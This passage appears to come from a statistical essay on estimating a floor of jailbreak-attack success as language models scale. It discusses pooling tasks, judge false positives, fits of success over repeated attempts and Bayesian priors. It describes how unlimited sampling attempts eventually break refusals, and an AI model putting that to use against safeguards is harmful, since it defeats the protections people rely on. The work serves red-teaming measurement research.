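In the running example, sampling noise gives the estimated floor a standard error of 3.2 points with 500 prompts per model. Pooling 16 independent tasks with the same floor would reduce this to 0.8 points. But every task uses the same few models, so their errors may be correlated. If 10% run-to-run noise affected all the tasks alike, the standard error could not fall below about 2.5 points, no matter how many tasks the analyst added.

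A shared floor is also a strong assumption. Pooling one task that has a 10% floor with nine that have none would give a shared floor of about 1%, which is wrong for all ten. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, persistent errors were more common on two of the benchmarks and on reasoning tasks than elsewhere. For the same requests, SABER's parameter *a* ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 across attacks, targets and judges.

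If unrelated tasks have nearly the same floor, the first thing to check is whether they share a judge, because its false positives could produce the same floor on all of them.

Pooling prompts within a task has better support. *Escaping Alignment* fits the success rates of 400 prompts using five parameters, with a mean absolute error of 0.036, compared with 0.034 for separate fits that use 800 parameters in total. Under the stricter labels, a fit to half of the prompts predicted the unbroken share of the other half to within a factor of about 1.2. For several tasks, a compromise is to give each its own floor and estimate how much the floors vary, so that data from the other tasks influence the estimate for a task with little data only to the extent that the floors are similar.

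### Theory as a prior

The unpredictability of text is a strong theoretical reason to expect a floor on training loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides this unpredictability into a part that more context could resolve and a subjective part that it could not.

Attack success has no such lower limit, because attacks never succeed on a model that refuses everything. An argument for a floor therefore has to assume that the model remains useful. If 2% of the test prompts are identical to requests from people with legitimate reasons, a developer may want models of every size to answer them. Giving the model more context, such as who is asking, might lower the floor. The prompts are therefore worth inspecting for ambiguity, but this argument doesn't predict a particular floor.

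Ordinary random sampling from a language model gives every possible response some probability, so without filters or restrictions on the output, no prompt has q exactly equal to zero. Unlimited attempts would therefore eventually succeed. But q can be positive for every model and still approach zero as models grow, so this does not imply a floor.

Ignatov shows that F(k), the curve over attempts, must be completely monotone if the order of attempts doesn't matter and attempts could continue indefinitely. The three-point formula then gives a guaranteed upper limit on the share of unbreakable prompts. For example, if 60% of prompts are unbroken after 10 attempts and 50% after 20, at most 47% can be unbreakable. There is no equivalent proof for model size, where complete monotonicity remains an assumption.

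None of these arguments justifies setting the prior probability of a floor close to 0 or 1. A direct human measurement, like the one for CIFAR10, would be a better basis for a prior. Without one, the analyst can at least report how much the result depends on the prior. With the Bayes factor of 9 to 1 for a floor from the earlier example, a prior of 50% becomes 90%, and a prior of 10% becomes 50%.
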